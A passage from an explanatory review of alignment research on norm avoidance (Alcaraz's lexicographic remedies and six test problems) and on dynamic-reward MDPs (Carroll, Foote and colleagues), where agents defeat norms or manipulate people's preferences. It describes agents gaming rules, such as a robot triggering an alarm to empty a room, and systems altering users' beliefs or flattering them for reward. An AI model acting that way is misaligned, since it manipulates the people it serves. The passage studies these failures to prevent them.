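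To define norm avoidance, Alcaraz distinguishes a violation from non-compliance. An agent violates a norm if it does what the norm forbids while the norm is in force. If an exception has defeated the norm, the same act is only non-compliance, which can be perfectly reasonable. For example, a car may drive onto the pavement to let a fire engine past. Non-compliance is acceptable in two situations:

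- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The norm was defeated on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no compliant path would have left the norm in force.

Otherwise it is norm avoidance. (As Alcaraz words the definition, a move counts as avoidance if either condition fails. His own first test case meets only one of them, yet he accepts the agent's behaviour there, so the definition works only if avoidance requires both to fail.)

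The agent also needs a way to tell whether it was responsible for defeating the norm. Let $D$ be −1 when an exception defeats norm $n$ and 0 otherwise. $Q_D(s,a,n)$ is the lowest value of $D$ that the agent can expect to meet after action $a$, if it then does its best to keep the norm in force. The agent is responsible if another action would have been better in this respect:

$$\exists x\in A(s)\ \text{such that}\ Q_D(s,x,n)>Q_D(s,a,n)$$

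Suppose a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. If it could leave on time but lingers at the stop, $Q_D$ is −1 for lingering and 0 for leaving, so the tram is responsible for its lateness. If a fallen tree makes the tram late whatever it does, $Q_D$ is −1 for every action and the tram is not responsible. The program stores this result, so lateness the tram caused by lingering does not excuse speeding later.

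Alcaraz uses the lowest value of $D$ rather than the sum because a defeated norm can stay defeated for many steps. With a sum, an agent would seem responsible merely for taking a longer route after someone else had defeated the norm.

### Three remedies and six tests

Alcaraz proposes three lexicographic orders that use this test:

- **Lex** minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, and only then considers the reward.
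- **Lex-C** adds two criteria before the reward. The agent reaches as many goals as it can, and then minimises non-compliance of every kind.
- **Lex-O** has the same order as Lex-C, but it excuses some non-compliance. The agent must have defeated the norm on a best path to one of its goals, with as few violations as possible and no expectation of disregarding the norm afterwards.

He used six small problems to compare them with the policy that earns the most reward. A tick means the agent did what he considers correct.

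| Problem | Correct behaviour | Highest reward | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's road and there is no detour | Drive on the pavement | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| The same, but with a longer detour | Take the detour | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| An agent may buy energy from the national grid if it has used less than the best amount from a shared pool | Don't use less in order to buy | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
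| The same, but using less also helps the neighbours, which is a second goal | Help the neighbours, then buy | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| A tram may speed if it is late, and earns more by waiting for passengers | Leave on time | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| The same, but serving a busy stop is a second goal | Wait there, then make up time by shortening the next stop | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The policy with the highest reward failed five times, twice through norm avoidance and three times by breaking the norm. Lex fails when somebody else has defeated the norm and a compliant detour exists, because it checks only for exceptions that the agent caused. Lex-C takes the detour, but in the fourth problem it reaches only one of the two goals. Alcaraz concedes that this failure is debatable and that anyone who disagrees with him about the right answer may prefer Lex-C.

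Six successes out of six are limited evidence, because each problem has only a handful of states and no randomness, and Alcaraz judges the results by the definition that the remedies implement. The tests show that the rules do what he intended, but not how well an agent can learn the extra Q-values in a large environment or how often designers will overlook an exception. Lex-C and Lex-O also need somebody to label the agent's goals.

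Another difficulty arises in the bathroom example if the designer writes the norm as "do not enter, except when the room is empty". Lex does well with this norm. It uses the room if it is already empty but does not set off the alarm, because the robot would then be responsible for the exception. Lex-C and Lex-O make the same needless detours as the context-blind robot. They take the hall even when the room is empty, because the hall is a fully compliant route to the same goal.

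The designer could instead say that the norm applies only while somebody is inside. Lex-C and Lex-O would then use a free room, but none of the three remedies would stop the alarm. Once the occupant has left, no norm applies to the room, so there is no exception for the robot to be responsible for or to disregard. Whether the remedies work therefore depends on whether the designer describes an empty room as an exception to the norm or as a case outside it. That choice makes no difference to a penalty.

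Even Lex treats the alarm and the knock alike, since both make the robot responsible for the empty room. Waiting can also count against the robot under Lex. If occupants leave at random, a robot that waits at the fork gives them more time to leave than one that walks straight in. By Alcaraz's test, the waiting robot is responsible when the room becomes free, so Lex sends it down the hall.

Alcaraz names two further gaps. Two agents could defeat each other's norms, so that neither is responsible for its own exception. And without more information from an expert, a program may not be able to tell a true exception from a norm that merely gives way to a more important one. He expects agents that learn from demonstrations to cause less trouble, provided the demonstrators do not avoid norms themselves. That seems right for an agent that copies actions. But an agent that infers only a penalty for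 entering an occupied room, and plans over the augmented state, could still discover that it can use the alarm to avoid the penalty.

### When the agent can change what people want

The alarm changes whether anybody is in the bathroom. A robot might also change whether people mind being walked in on. Suppose that after one intrusion the residents give up on privacy and stop objecting. Over four trips on which the bathroom is occupied, a considerate robot scores 4 × (−5) = −20. A robot that always walks in scores −12 on the first trip and −2 on each of the others, for a total of −18. If the residents' current feelings determine each reward, the robot therefore scores higher by intruding so that they stop objecting.

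In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call this kind of problem a dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP). It is a tuple $(S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta)$. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a possible state of the person's mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $T(s',\theta'|s,\theta,a)$ lets the agent's actions change the person as well as the world.

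The reward in a DR-MDP looks like a contextual reward with $\theta$ in place of $c$. But everybody can agree that an occupied room calls for one reward function and an empty room for another, whereas the reward functions in a DR-MDP give conflicting evaluations of the same behaviour. The residents would have condemned the fourth intrusion before they changed, but would not now. A designer can add $\theta$ to the state, but must still decide which of these judgements to use.

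In the paper's main example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but once it has changed him he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, it breaks even after two exposures and gains from the third onwards. No policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob, who would never want to be shown the material, and the changed Bob, who would always want to be.

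Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Cannot help people improve on that, and may still influence them |
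| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Less capable, and may still influence people |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

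Several of these objectives resemble ones already in use. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to optimising real-time reward. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come close to optimising final reward, which Carroll and colleagues connect with flattery. Training a model of someone's preferences once and then optimising for those preferences can amount to optimising initial reward.

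An assistant judged by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, which changes his preferences and makes him miserable.

Planning over a shorter period does not reliably help either. A delivery robot that considers only one trip has no reason to wear the residents down, because −12 is worse than −5. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it, even though looking further ahead might lead it to choose something else.

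ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it cannot improve by one of these reward functions without making it worse by another. For Bob, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

The test may be too lenient for the delivery robot. A robot that always walks in passes if the residents who value privacy would still prefer an intrusive robot to no deliveries. Always walking in is the best policy by the standards of residents who no longer mind, so no other policy improves on it by both their standards and those of the residents who value privacy. A considerate robot also passes, and ParetoUD gives no way to choose between the two.

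These small thought experiments assume that the designer knows every possible $\theta$ and how each action changes it. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also leave out why a person might welcome a change. People use educational programs and therapy chatbots because they want to change, and the same numbers could represent a harmful influence or a helpful one.

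Carroll and colleagues suggest that $\theta$ could also represent the combined preferences of a group, which would bring the model closer to norms. Norms can change, and Eriksson and colleagues found that attitudes to headphones had relaxed in most of the societies they compared. An agent that always followed the norms it started with would keep enforcing the old standard, while one that follows current norms may benefit from speeding up changes that suit it.
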